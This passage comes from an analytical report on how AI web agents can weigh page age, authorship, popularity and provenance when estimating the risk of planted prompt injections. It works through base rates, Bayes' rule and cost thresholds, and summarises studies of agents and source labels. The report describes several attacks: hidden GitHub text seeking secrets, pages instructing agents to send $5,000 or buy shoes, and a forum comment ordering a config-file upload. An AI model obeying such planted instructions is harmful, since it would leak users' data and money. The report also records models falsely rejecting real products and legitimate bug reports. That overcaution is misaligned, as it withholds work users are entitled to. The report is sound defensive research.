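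The reviewers didn't individually check matches in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display, because they reasoned that such phrases have no ordinary use there. This is plausible, but header text meant for an AI is often harmless. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a study for Signals Corps, which sells security for agents, Andrews (2026) examined 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl. She found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI systems, and nearly all of them just pointed agents to another file. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

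Pranks and protests also make up much of the collection that Khodayari and colleagues analysed, which included results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. More than half of its 15,387 instructions were meant to disrupt the AI's work, for instance by making it print the word "cabbage" five million times. About a quarter were meant to stop AI companies from reusing personal information or copyrighted text. Only 13, on 10 of the 11,722 affected pages, were meant to steal data. If the same share of affected pages in Common Crawl contains such instructions, an agent reading its pages at random would meet one such page in about 150 million.

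Google scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl in a similar way. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify whether each was out of place on the page, and had people review the results. Most of the raw matches were educational material about prompt injection. The rest were mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests to leave the site alone, and guidance from site owners on how to summarise their pages. One owner tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

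The number of malicious instructions in Google's scans rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or thousands, and the percentage doesn't provide a base rate.

Searching for phrases misses attacks in other words or languages, and text that a site shows only to agents. It can also flag pages that warn about the problem. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, an article about real attacks, opens with a notice instructing AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. A careless filter could flag that instruction.

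Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, tried the phrase method on a month of GitHub posts, and 116 of its 123 matches were false alarms. They then searched for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. In 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, they found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI, or 16 per million. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million posts.

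Those attacks were more serious than most on the open web. In 19 of them, the attacker wanted the agent to reveal passwords or other secrets. But Nakibly and Babo saw no clear upward trend between June and September 2026, when the monthly counts were 15, 5, 8 and 4. They didn't count attacks in plain sight, so the true rate is higher than one in 3.3 million by an unknown amount.

### What the archive copies reveal about age

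The year-old archive copies described earlier were one of three sets that Khodayari and colleagues checked.

| Time before the crawl | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already held the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

About 89% of the affected pages had a copy from a year earlier, so a rule that distrusted pages less than a year old would have caught at most 11% of them. Applying the same rule to passages instead of pages would have caught between 30% and 41%. The lower figure counts the 2,948 pages whose year-old copy lacked the instruction, and the higher figure adds the pages that had no year-old copy. With a three-month cutoff, the passage rule would have caught at most 11%.

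Turning these percentages into a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often ordinary pages look new by the same test, and Khodayari and colleagues had no matched sample of clean pages. If 1% of ordinary pages had no year-old copy, a missing copy would be 11 times as common among planted pages as among ordinary ones. If half of ordinary pages had no copy, a missing copy would be about four and a half times as common among ordinary pages, and an agent should find a new page slightly reassuring. Passage age has the same problem, because honest owners often edit their pages.

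The pages also aren't independent. One wording appeared on 1,463 pages from just two hosts (roughly, sites). If the owner of one of those hosts had added the text a few months earlier or later, the percentages in the table could have moved by several points. All 9,676 pages came from 285 hosts, and site operators had written most of the instructions. The archive figures therefore reflect the habits of a few hundred site owners, most of whom weren't trying to steal from anyone.

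A crawl also records the web at one time, so it catches long-lasting text more often than text that disappears within days. It could therefore badly understate brief attacks timed to a news event or a software release. This bias isn't a problem for estimating what an agent meets while browsing at random, because the agent also sees the web at one moment.

The attackers on GitHub weren't newcomers either. Among the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, the median account was 2.8 years old when the attack was posted, and only two were less than a month old. Nakibly and Babo also checked the introductory pages of 250,000 newly created projects and found no attacks. The fact that text had stayed online didn't show that anyone had approved it. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, including some in reports that the maintainers had closed.

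Age may be even weaker evidence of honesty. The domains in *CRED-1*, most of which fact-checkers or researchers consider unreliable to some degree, have a median age of 14 years. *CRED-1* concludes that domain age is not a strong sign of misinformation, unlike in phishing, where domains tend to be new. Its scoring formula still gives older domains slightly more credit.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because *CRED-1* has no comparison group of reliable sites. If reliable news sites had a median age of 25 years, a young domain would still be a warning sign. The dataset also favours old domains because one of its two sources is a 2016 list of 825 domains, and any of those that have stayed registered are about ten years old or more. Half of the sites in the dataset mix accurate reporting with misleading material, and 94 are satire. The figures do show that an agent that trusted every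 domain over ten years old would trust a great many unreliable sites.

### Popularity and authorship

Popularity looks somewhat more useful. Khodayari and colleagues compared the affected domains with a ranking of the web's most popular sites and found that planted instructions were less common on the top 10,000 domains and much more common beyond the top 100,000. But in some categories, including job listings and shopping, rates were high even on very popular sites, which fits the fact that strangers write many of those sites' pages.

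The GitHub data allow a rough likelihood ratio for authorship. GitHub labels each author by their connection to the project. Authors with no connection wrote 29 (67%) of the 43 attacks and 63 (9%) of the 719 hidden notes that restricted agents or steered their writing without attacking them. The 719 exclude projects' notes to their own agents, which insiders wrote by definition. An attack was therefore between seven and eight times as likely as a harmless note to have an outsider as its author.

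This ratio applies only to hidden text addressed to AI. Outsiders also file many honest bug reports, so an agent would be wrong to become eight times more suspicious of every stranger's report. Nakibly and Babo recommend a narrower use of authorship, which is to remove hidden text by outsiders before an agent reads it and keep hidden text by the project's own members. Removing all hidden text would also stop these attacks, but it would break the notes that projects leave for their own agents.

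### From a warning sign to a probability

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the likelihood ratio. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a page is planted divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 8 pages per million are planted and that newness is ten times more common among planted pages than among honest ones, which is generous given the archive figures. About 80 of every million new pages would then be planted. An agent that discarded every new page would lose about 12,500 honest pages for each planted one.

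A single sign would need a likelihood ratio of about 125,000 to make a page more likely planted than not. If weaker signs are independent, their ratios multiply, so three signs with a ratio of 10 each would have a combined ratio of 1,000 and raise the probability that the page was planted to about 0.8%. But age and links are not independent, because a new page has had little time to gain links. An agent that treated "new" and "unlinked" as separate evidence would count much of the same evidence twice.

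Nakibly and Babo's own search shows how strong a sign has to be when attacks are this rare. Their software found hidden text, had two language models judge it, and removed anything copied from a project's templates. It labelled 1,019 posts as attacks, of which human reviewers confirmed 32. The label was about 100,000 times more common among attacks than among other posts, yet 97% of the posts it was applied to were not attacks. The software also missed 11 of the 43 real attacks.

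The instructions in a passage can be much stronger evidence than its age. Legitimate pages almost never instruct AI assistants to upload a user's configuration file, so an agent that reads the Gridpull forum comment hardly needs to know that the comment is a day old. Age could be more useful on the resold domain, where nothing in the wording is suspicious. But 8 per million is the wrong base rate there, because it counts planted instructions. Pages containing lies meant to mislead an agent are probably far more common, though nobody has measured how many there are.

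### When to check a page and when to discard it

A low probability can still justify caution if a mistake would be expensive. Let p be the probability that a page is planted, C the cost of rejecting an honest page, and H the harm from trusting a planted one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Trusting the page then costs pH on average, while rejecting it costs (1 − p)C. Rejecting is cheaper when

pH > (1 − p)C.

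Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + H) > C, so the agent should reject the page when

p > C/(C + H).

If trusting a planted page is as bad as rejecting an honest one, an agent should reject a page when the probability that it was planted exceeds one half. If trusting a planted page is 999 times worse, that threshold falls to one in a thousand.

Unit 42 found real web pages with a hidden instruction to send $5,000 to an attacker through PayPal. Suppose an agent is about to pay a $5,000 bill using account details from a web page, and that discarding a legitimate page would waste $5 of the user's time. The agent should then discard the page only if the chance that it's malicious is above 5/5,005, or about 1,000 in a million. For a new page the chance is 80 in a million, far below the threshold, so the agent shouldn't discard it.

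The agent could also check the details somewhere else before paying. Suppose a check costs one cent, catches 90% of planted pages and wrongly stops 1% of honest payments, at a cost of $5 each time. If k is the price of the check, s the share of planted pages it catches and f the share of honest payments it stops, checking costs on average

k + (1 − p)fC + p(1 − s)H.

All of these prices and error rates are invented, but they show how the best choice changes with the probability.

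| Probability that the page is planted | Average cost of trusting it | Average cost of checking it | Average cost of discarding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per million, no warning sign | 4 cents | 6.4 cents | $5.00 |
| 80 per million, one weak sign | 40 cents | 10 cents | $5.00 |
| 10% | $500 | $50.06 | $4.50 |

With no warning sign, checking a page costs slightly more than it saves, mainly because a check sometimes stops an honest payment. With one weak sign, checking is worth four times its cost compared with trusting the page, but discarding the page would still be wasteful. Checking becomes worthwhile when the chance that the page is deceptive reaches about 13 in a million, and discarding only when it reaches about 1 in 100.

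The amount at stake matters just as much. Unit 42 also describes a page that tried to make agents buy a $45 pair of running shoes. At a rate of 80 per million, the expected loss is less than half a cent, so even a one-cent check would cost more than it saved.

These calculations simplify the payment case. Most of the 8 pages per million contain pranks or protests, so a random page is much less likely than that to steal a payment. But when an agent is about to pay an unfamiliar account because a web page supplied the details, that page is no longer a random one, and the agent should estimate the probability again with that in mind. Agents read thousands of pages for every payment they make, so a careful check before each payment adds little to their total work.

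### Searches that attract attackers

Attackers choose their targets, so an average over the whole web can be badly wrong for a particular job. Of the 43 attacks on GitHub, 19 were in projects run by six major technology companies. Nine contained the names of tools or output fields that the target agent used, which means the attacker had studied its setup.

Google's Gemini CLI, a programming assistant, received four of the attacks. GitHub numbers a project's reports and proposed changes in sequence, and these four fell within a run of about 7,300 numbers between March and August 2026. That is roughly 550 attacks per million reports and proposed changes, compared with 0.3 per million across GitHub. The Gemini CLI rate is somewhat overstated because the run starts and ends with an attack, but an agent sorting the project's bug reports still faces a risk hundreds of times higher than average.

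Hidden instructions are even more common in job applications. *Measuring real-world prompt injection attacks in LLM-based resume screening* (2026), cited by Nakibly and Babo, found them in about 1% of real résumés. At that base rate, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability that a résumé contains hidden instructions to about 9%, which is enough to justify having a person look at it.

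The base rate is even higher for some web searches. In the earlier example from Bing, scam sites made up 10% of the results for one bitcoin search and 30% for another. These sites were meant to fool people, but an agent could fall for them too. A sign with a ratio of 10 raises the probability that a page is a scam from 10% to about 53%, or from 30% to 81%. Domain age could be quite useful in these searches, because many scam sites are new and the agent has plenty of other pages to choose from.

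An agent therefore needs a rough idea of how much attackers would gain from the particular request. They would gain almost nothing from a question about the height of a mountain but a great deal from a request to install software on a company's computers, so the agent should assume a higher probability of an attack in the second case before it checks any dates. Nobody has measured the base rate for requests like the Gridpull one, so any figure would be a judgement.

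### When a model rejects a real product

Too much suspicion does harm that a count of successful attacks doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues, who tested search agents against forged authority and false consensus, also asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source agent. The ten requests were for high-stakes jobs, such as payroll or trading. In the clean version of the test, the search results contained no planted pages.

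Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or the use of an OpenClaw add-on in 8 of the 10 clean cases, and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer in all 10. Chen and colleagues then planted three pages recommending an add-on that doesn't exist. Claude Sonnet refused all 10 requests, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake add-on all 10 times and gave the exact command to install it.

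GPT-5.5, a larger model, did little better, accepting 16 of 18 fake add-ons in a test that covered OpenClaw and two other products. Claude Sonnet would score perfectly here if only attacks counted, but so would a program that refused every request.

The evidence doesn't suggest that Claude Sonnet falsely rejected requests about OpenClaw only because OpenClaw was too new for it to recognise. The model rejected none of the three clean requests about Hermes Agent, another new agent framework, and none of eight about other developer tools. Three cases are very few, but if the model rejected clean requests about Hermes Agent as often as those about OpenClaw, it would accept all three less than 1% of the time.

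The risk of the task also mattered. Chen and colleagues rewrote four of the OpenClaw requests so that the add-on would only read information, for example by summarising flight prices instead of booking flights. The false rejection rate fell from 80% to zero, although the model still failed to give a useful answer in three of the four cases. The false rejections seem to have come from the task's risk combined with something particular to OpenClaw, possibly the publicity about malicious OpenClaw add-ons, which would be a fair reason for caution. The cause remains uncertain because Chen and colleagues didn't separately vary how well the model knew a product and how much evidence the search returned.

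Higher stakes raise H in the threshold formula, which lowers the probability at which an agent should hold back. This makes extra caution reasonable, but it's a mistake to treat a product as more likely to be fake because the stakes are high. An agent asked to give an add-on access to payroll could say that OpenClaw is real, explain that some of its add-ons have been malicious, and ask the user to confirm the publisher. Telling her that a real product is fake misleads her without making her any safer.

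Nakibly and Babo found false rejection in a different setting. They gave the 43 GitHub attacks to five models, then repeated the test with the hidden text removed. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the original posts and 6 of the cleaned ones. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the counts were 16 and 4. Something in the visible text apparently led the models to reject the cleaned posts, and the maintainer would have lost a legitimate bug report each time they did.

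Neither model obeyed any of the attacks, so their caution worked. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 handled the attacks better, pointing out the hidden instruction in 24 of the original cases, often while completing the maintainer's task. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, was the only one of the five that obeyed any attacks, following 8 of the 43.

### News, small publishers and urgent fixes

False rejection does the most damage where honest pages look just like the ones an agent has learned to avoid. Breaking news is the simplest case. If something happened this morning, every page about it is at most a few hours old, whether honest or planted. The likelihood ratio for newness is therefore 1, so a page's age is no evidence of whether it is honest. The publisher's record may still help, although the first accurate report sometimes comes from a witness or a little-known local site.

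An agent has to compare a page's age with what is normal for that sort of page. A day-old report of yesterday's election is ordinary, but if the installation command changed a day ago in a manual that had not been edited for years, that is unusual, and the agent should find out why the command changed.

Small publishers have the same difficulty with links and popularity. An agent that required links from other sites would reject about 42% of the sites on the web map used in the TrustRank paper. Planted instructions are more common on less popular domains, but even if the rate there were ten times the average, only about one page in 12,500 would contain one.

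How much the agent loses by rejecting a small site also depends on what else it has found. If twenty pages agree on a recipe, the agent loses almost nothing by dropping one, so it can be choosy. In the Gridpull case, dropping the week-old blog post would leave the agent without a safe command, so C is the value of the whole task.

Errors from wrongly distrusting new pages don't cancel out. When a fact changes, the pages that report the change are newer than the pages that are now wrong. An agent that prefers old pages will tend to discard the correct ones, and its remaining sources may then all agree on the outdated claim.

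Urgent security fixes are the hardest case for a rule about age. Suppose the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, release an emergency patch for a critical flaw, and a site owner asks an agent that afternoon to secure her server. Every page about the patch is new. A seven-day delay would leave the server exposed, and attackers often start exploiting a serious flaw within days of its disclosure.

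The threshold rises in such a case because rejecting an honest page is expensive. If a week's delay had an expected cost of $2,000 and installing a fake patch would cost $20,000 (both figures are invented), the threshold would be 2,000/22,000, or about 9%. The agent should therefore act on a page that has a 5% chance of being fake, even if it can't check the page.

The agent can usually check. It can get the release from PHP's official site and verify the developers' signature, which takes a few seconds and works just as well on an hour-old patch.

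## How current agents respond to dates, sources and authority labels

An agent verifies a signature or looks up an archived copy only if something prompts it to, so it matters how its model already reacts to dates, source names and labels in the text it reads. Researchers usually test this by changing only one of these signals in a text. Models do react, but not always in ways that would protect them.

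An early experiment suggested that a page's relevance to the question influenced models more than its apparent credibility. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave models pairs of web passages with opposite answers. They measured each passage's win rate, the share of its pairings in which the model adopted its answer. Adding scientific references or more confident wording left a passage's win rate about the same or lowered it, while adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised it substantially.

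Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023 and didn't show them the pages' addresses or publication dates. The experiment therefore tested signs of credibility that any author can add to a text, and a model that ignores those signs isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the SearchGEO tests, forged experts and institutions misled newer models, which suggests that responding to such signs can be worse than ignoring them.

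### A preference for newer dates

The most direct test of dates used reranking, in which a search engine retrieves a batch of passages and a language model sorts them by relevance. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries. They then put an invented publication date in front of each passage, rising by one year per rank from 1926 for the first passage to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank the passages again. The order would stay roughly the same if a model ignored the dates and would reverse if it sorted only by newest date.

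All seven models promoted passages with newer dates. The average year of the top ten rose by between 0.8 years (Qwen2.5-72B on one set of queries) and 4.8 years (Llama 3 8B on the other), and one passage moved 95 places. These increases are small compared with the 90 years a complete reversal would have produced. Some of the shift may be ordinary instability in the rankings, because the top ten started with the ten oldest dates and any passage that moved into it would have raised the average.

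Fang and colleagues also asked four of the models to choose between pairs of passages that people had judged equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. The models switched to the one dated 2025 up to 25% of the time on average. Instability could account for some of these reversals too.

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. The best evidence on newer models concerns the dates of events rather than the dates of pages. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used fictional scenarios in which two sources disagree, for example about where something is or who has custody of it. The study separately varied which report described the later event and which report came last in the prompt. Changing which event was later moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 99.8 percentage points, while changing the order of the text moved them by 0.2.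 For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 25.3 and 2.3.

Relying on the later event makes sense if the question is who has a parcel now. In the Gridpull case, a preference for newer dates would favor the blogger's correct, week-old post over the 2016 manual. But the buyer of the old domain could get the same advantage by typing in today's date.

AI search products also tend to cite newer pages than Google does. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) reports that the pages they cited about cars had median ages of 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 days for Google's results, counting only pages with a date that software could extract. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), 61% of the dated pages cited for time-sensitive queries were less than a month old, compared with 32% for all queries. These figures don't separate the effect of the model from that of its search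 tool, but they suggest that the products adjust to the kind of question.

Some researchers treat a preference for new pages as a virtue. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades 3,996 web sources that 12 AI models and search tools returned for 100 queries. One of its eight grades is for freshness, and a page gets full marks if it has clearly been updated recently. Another is for the domain's authority, which includes a long-standing reputation. GPT-5 scored highest both overall and on domain authority.

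Grading freshness is reasonable, since it would penalise the Gridpull manual for not mentioning that its helper package is gone. But it rewards new text instead of treating it with suspicion, and the two grades together favour a recently changed page on an old, respected site, such as the forum thread with yesterday's malicious comment. The automated grader also differed most from human graders on freshness, by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point scale.

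Dates don't affect every judgement. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked leading models whether a person or an AI had written each of 190 documents, then changed every year in the documents to 2026 and asked again. The answers didn't change. A genuine date of 2015 would nearly prove that a person wrote the text, so the models could have relied on dates, but they seem to have judged by the writing.

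### Suspicion of unfamiliar things

A model can prefer recent dates and still doubt that recent papers exist. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can tell genuine citations from invented ones. All the models in the original comparison flagged genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 as invented far more often than genuine papers from 2021 to 2023, and they flagged nearly all the recent ones. Two models added later with more recent training data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, didn't show this increase.

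The models apparently took a paper's absence from their training data as evidence that it didn't exist. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes a similar problem with cosmetic ingredients, food supplements and laws. Most models struggled to tell real examples that became public between February and September 2026 from invented ones, but did better with examples from 2023.

Training data can serve as a rough archive. If a model recalls Gridpull from training, the name existed before the training data ended, and an attacker can't add to that data afterwards. But a model's failure to recall a name is even weaker evidence than the name's absence from a web archive, because the model may not have retained everything it was trained on. An agent that doesn't recognise a package should look it up rather than treat it as fake.

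### Familiar sources

Source names can matter more to an agent than how well an item meets the user's request. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers and let them search the web. They compared items from different sites that met the same requirements and appeared at the same positions in the search results. Every model chose items from some sites more often than equally good items from others, and the models largely agreed on which sites. For example, ten models favoured Booking.com, and half the models avoided Expedia.

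Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. The agent typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a site the model favoured and the better one came from a site it avoided. The figure was 2% when the sites were swapped. With two neutral sites it was 19%, which is a fair measure of how often the models made this mistake when site names didn't sway them.

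To separate the effect of a site's name from other differences between sites, the researchers also swapped the sources shown for pairs of items without changing the titles or descriptions. Every model chose an item more often when it carried a favoured site's label. The increase ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of item. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it was 27 points for products and 14 for research papers.

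Most of the effect came from the web address. When the researchers hid all source information and then restored only the address, they saw more than 80% of the full effect in nine of the 11 models they compared. An address is harder to fake than a name in the text, but the buyer of Gridpull's old domain already owns the address that programmers recognise.

Some of this preference is a sensible response to missing information. When a listing gave no price, the models sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop usually had low prices. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 2.8 to 28.3 points. But Qwen3.5-27B still chose the favoured site's product about 94% of the time, so missing prices explain little of its preference.

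*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences in 12 mostly small or older models. For each of 3,855 news events, a model chose among articles from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the larger models chose, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The models' preferences also depended, reasonably, on the subject. They chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if it was about health, but only 19% of the time if it was about computer vision.

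Khan and colleagues also replaced the outlets' names with their ages, which makes this one of the few direct tests of how models treat a source's age. The models often assigned an outlet a different level of prestige depending on whether the description gave its age in years or the year it was established, even though the two meant the same thing. Models that treat equivalent statements of age differently are unlikely to weigh age consistently on real pages, where the wording varies much more.

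The models sometimes treated the same source differently when it appeared under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the full name, but only 53% when given the organisation's account name on X. Khan and colleagues warn that this reliance on surface resemblance could help impersonators.

Models favour some sources over others even when all of them are unfamiliar. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, attributed conflicting facts to invented government agencies, newspapers, people and social media accounts. Most of the 13 open-weight models tested favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. Someone who invents an official-sounding institute can therefore gain credibility with these models without imitating a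 real one.

Repetition could overturn this order. When Schuster and colleagues repeated a claim from a less credible source, models often preferred it to a claim from a more credible one. But repeating one institution's page hardly affected Gemini 3 Flash in the SearchGEO tests.

AI search products don't necessarily cite better sources than traditional search engines, even if models prefer respected sources in laboratory tests. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search products with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI products tended to cite less popular domains and did no better on credibility or safety. A model can only choose among the pages its search tool returns, and the tool may rank those pages quite differently than the model would.

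Information about the user also affects which sources agents cite. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections and gave them fixed search results. Adding a note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points. An agent can reasonably respect its user's taste in newspapers, but that preference shouldn't change its estimate of whether a page is true.

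### Text marked as untrusted

Agents' software can also label text as trusted or untrusted for the model. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such labels work, using 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action. Each prompt contained enough trusted evidence to determine the right action, and a policy on which kinds of source the agent could rely on. The researchers then added one more statement, which was marked as trusted and current in one version of the prompt and as untrusted and external in the other. Some of these statements supported the right action, and others supported a different one, such as canceling an order when the customer wanted an exchange.

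Changing only whether a statement was marked trusted or untrusted changed the models' actions in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% with a supporting one. These low rates are not a concern, because the other evidence was already enough to determine the correct action. The changes were mostly improvements. Marking a competing statement as untrusted instead of trusted corrected 4.0% of the actions and made 1.2% wrong.

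But statements marked untrusted still influenced the models. They chose wrongly 6.7% of the time with no added statement, 9.5% with an untrusted competing statement and 12.2% with a trusted one. Marking a statement untrusted therefore removed only about half of its effect.

The probabilities behind the models' choices follow the same pattern. Liao and colleagues scored a model's support for the right action by adding up

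log(q / (1 − q))

for each token in it, where q is the probability the model gives that token. A trusted competing statement lowered this score by an average of 2.08, and an untrusted one lowered it by 1.10. If the right action were a single token, its odds would fall to about an eighth of their original value in the first case and a third in the second. A model that fully obeyed the policy would not have moved at all in the second case.

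This remaining influence is most dangerous when better evidence is missing. In one task, a user authorised two bags for a flight, but the prompt also contained an outdated preference for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. It switched to four when the researchers removed the user's current instruction, and went back to two when they removed the old preference as well. Such failures occurred in 2.4% of comparisons.

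The policy mattered at least as much as the mark. When the researchers removed the policy, the error rate with an untrusted competing statement rose from 9.5% to 14.9%, almost as high as the 15.9% with a trusted one. The mark still changed about as many actions as before but hardly improved them. The policy's benefit varied greatly between models. Adding it cut this error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% for Mistral Small but had no clear benefit for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

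These tests used open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, and the marks were ordinary words in the prompt. Real agents separate users' text from web pages with special marks, which may work better, because developers train models to act on them.

### One bad page among good ones

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents discount an unreliable page that isn't labelled as unreliable. In each of its 300 cases, a user asks a harmless question and the search tool returns genuine results plus one unreliable page. The cases are divided equally among planted instructions, harmful advice, biased content, advertising and misinformation. The researchers tested 17 models in three kinds of search agent.

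The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1 mini in an agent that gave the model the results of one search. The same model's rate was 77.8% when it could decide to search again, and 57.4% in an agent designed for longer research. Dong and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the option to search again as the safest combination, at 4.6%.

These rates are much higher than an ordinary unreliable page would achieve, because the researchers kept only cases in which the page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. The comparisons between kinds of attack are more informative. GPT-5 resisted every planted instruction when it could search again, but it was still vulnerable to other attacks. Misinformation was the most successful kind of attack overall. As in SearchGEO, the models resisted planted instructions better than they resisted misinformation.

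Dong and colleagues wrote every unreliable page as if it had appeared on the day of the test. Newness didn't stop agents from believing these pages, but the study had no matching set of old pages, so we can't tell whether newness made agents more or less cautious.

Telling the agent that some websites might be unreliable helped very little. Having GPT-4.1 mini first remove suspicious pages from the search results cut the attack success rate by about half. It caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages, although it had done worst of all the models when answering users' questions. Evidently it could recognise many unreliable pages but didn't do so unless specifically asked.

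More searching also helped, but only when the agent used the searches it was allowed. When GPT-4.1 mini could make up to three, six or nine searches, attacks succeeded about 74% of the time regardless of the limit, because it usually stopped early. When the researchers forced it to use all its searches, the rate fell to 50% with three searches and 37% with nine. An agent can compare a suspicious claim with other sources only if it keeps searching after it finds a plausible answer.

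### Recognising the better source and relying on it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu, who ran the tests on event dates, also measured this gap between recognising good evidence and using it. In their scenarios, one source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight, according to later checks. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record. Separately, they asked which of the two conflicting answers it supported, then swapped the sources' records and asked again. If A and B are the two answers, the effect of the swap is

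P(model chooses B when B's source has the better record) − P(model chooses B when A's source has it).

Another test measured how much the models' choices depended on whether two reports came from separate observations or from the same one.

| Model | Correctly names the source with the better record | Effect of swapping the records, in percentage points | Effect of separate observations, in percentage points |
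|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could name the more reliable source almost every time, but Qwen3.8-27B's choices didn't depend on it at all. A simple calculation shows how much they should have. If only two answers are possible and the sources' records are a good guide to their accuracy, the odds in favour of the better source are

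(7/8 × 4/8) / (1/8 × 4/8) = 7 to 1.

A model that has to pick one answer should therefore side with the better source every time, which would make the effect of the swap 100 points. GPT-6 Sol did this. GPT-5.4 hardly used the records but responded strongly to whether reports were independent, which would help it against an attacker who writes several pages to support one lie. In a different test, independence had a 42.3-point effect on GPT-6 Sol, so even a single model's responses depend on how the evidence is arranged.

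The researchers then tried to make three Qwen models use the records. Restating the relevant facts in the prompt raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Organising the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below one point throughout.

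Specific instructions worked better than general ones in the shopping and news tests too. Telling models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices changed their preferences by at most 1.3 points, but telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7.4 to 22.5 points. In the news test, an instruction not to favour any outlet did little and sometimes made the preference stronger. Developers will therefore probably get better results by telling an agent what to check and how much weight to give each finding than by telling it to be careful or unbiased.

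On this evidence, current models use provenance only partly and often badly. The best of them can follow a source's record perfectly when the prompt states it, but real search results rarely include one. They mostly include dates, names and familiar addresses, which an attacker can type in, imitate or buy. An agent working on the Gridpull request would probably refuse the forum comment's order to upload a file. It could still install the buyer's package, because the resold domain is the address people associate with Gridpull and the search results don't show that its owner has changed.

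## How calibrated suspicion could be trained

Detailed prompts made some models use provenance better but barely changed others, and a developer can't write a prompt for every kind of page. Training might work more reliably if developers can define what they want the model to learn.

A sensible target is a probability,

P(planted, given the text and the vouched records),

where the vouched records are signals that someone other than the page's owner provides, such as an archive's first-seen date or a registry's record of who published a package. The agent's suspicion is calibrated if about 2% of the passages it rates at 2% really are planted. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because an agent that gave every page the average rate would be calibrated and useless. It also has to give planted pages higher probabilities than honest ones.

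The agent should choose its next action based on both its probability estimate and the stakes, using a threshold set by how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If the probability is trained separately from the threshold, developers can adjust the threshold without retraining the model, and high stakes are less likely to make the model judge a real product to be fake.

### Source markers in pretraining

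A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token of a vast amount of text, usually without being told where each document came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model trained this way on 160 billion tokens performed as well on average as one trained normally on 240 billion.

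The finished model scored 7.3 percentage points higher on common-sense questions when they followed the address of a trivia site than when they followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Even an invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved its answers.

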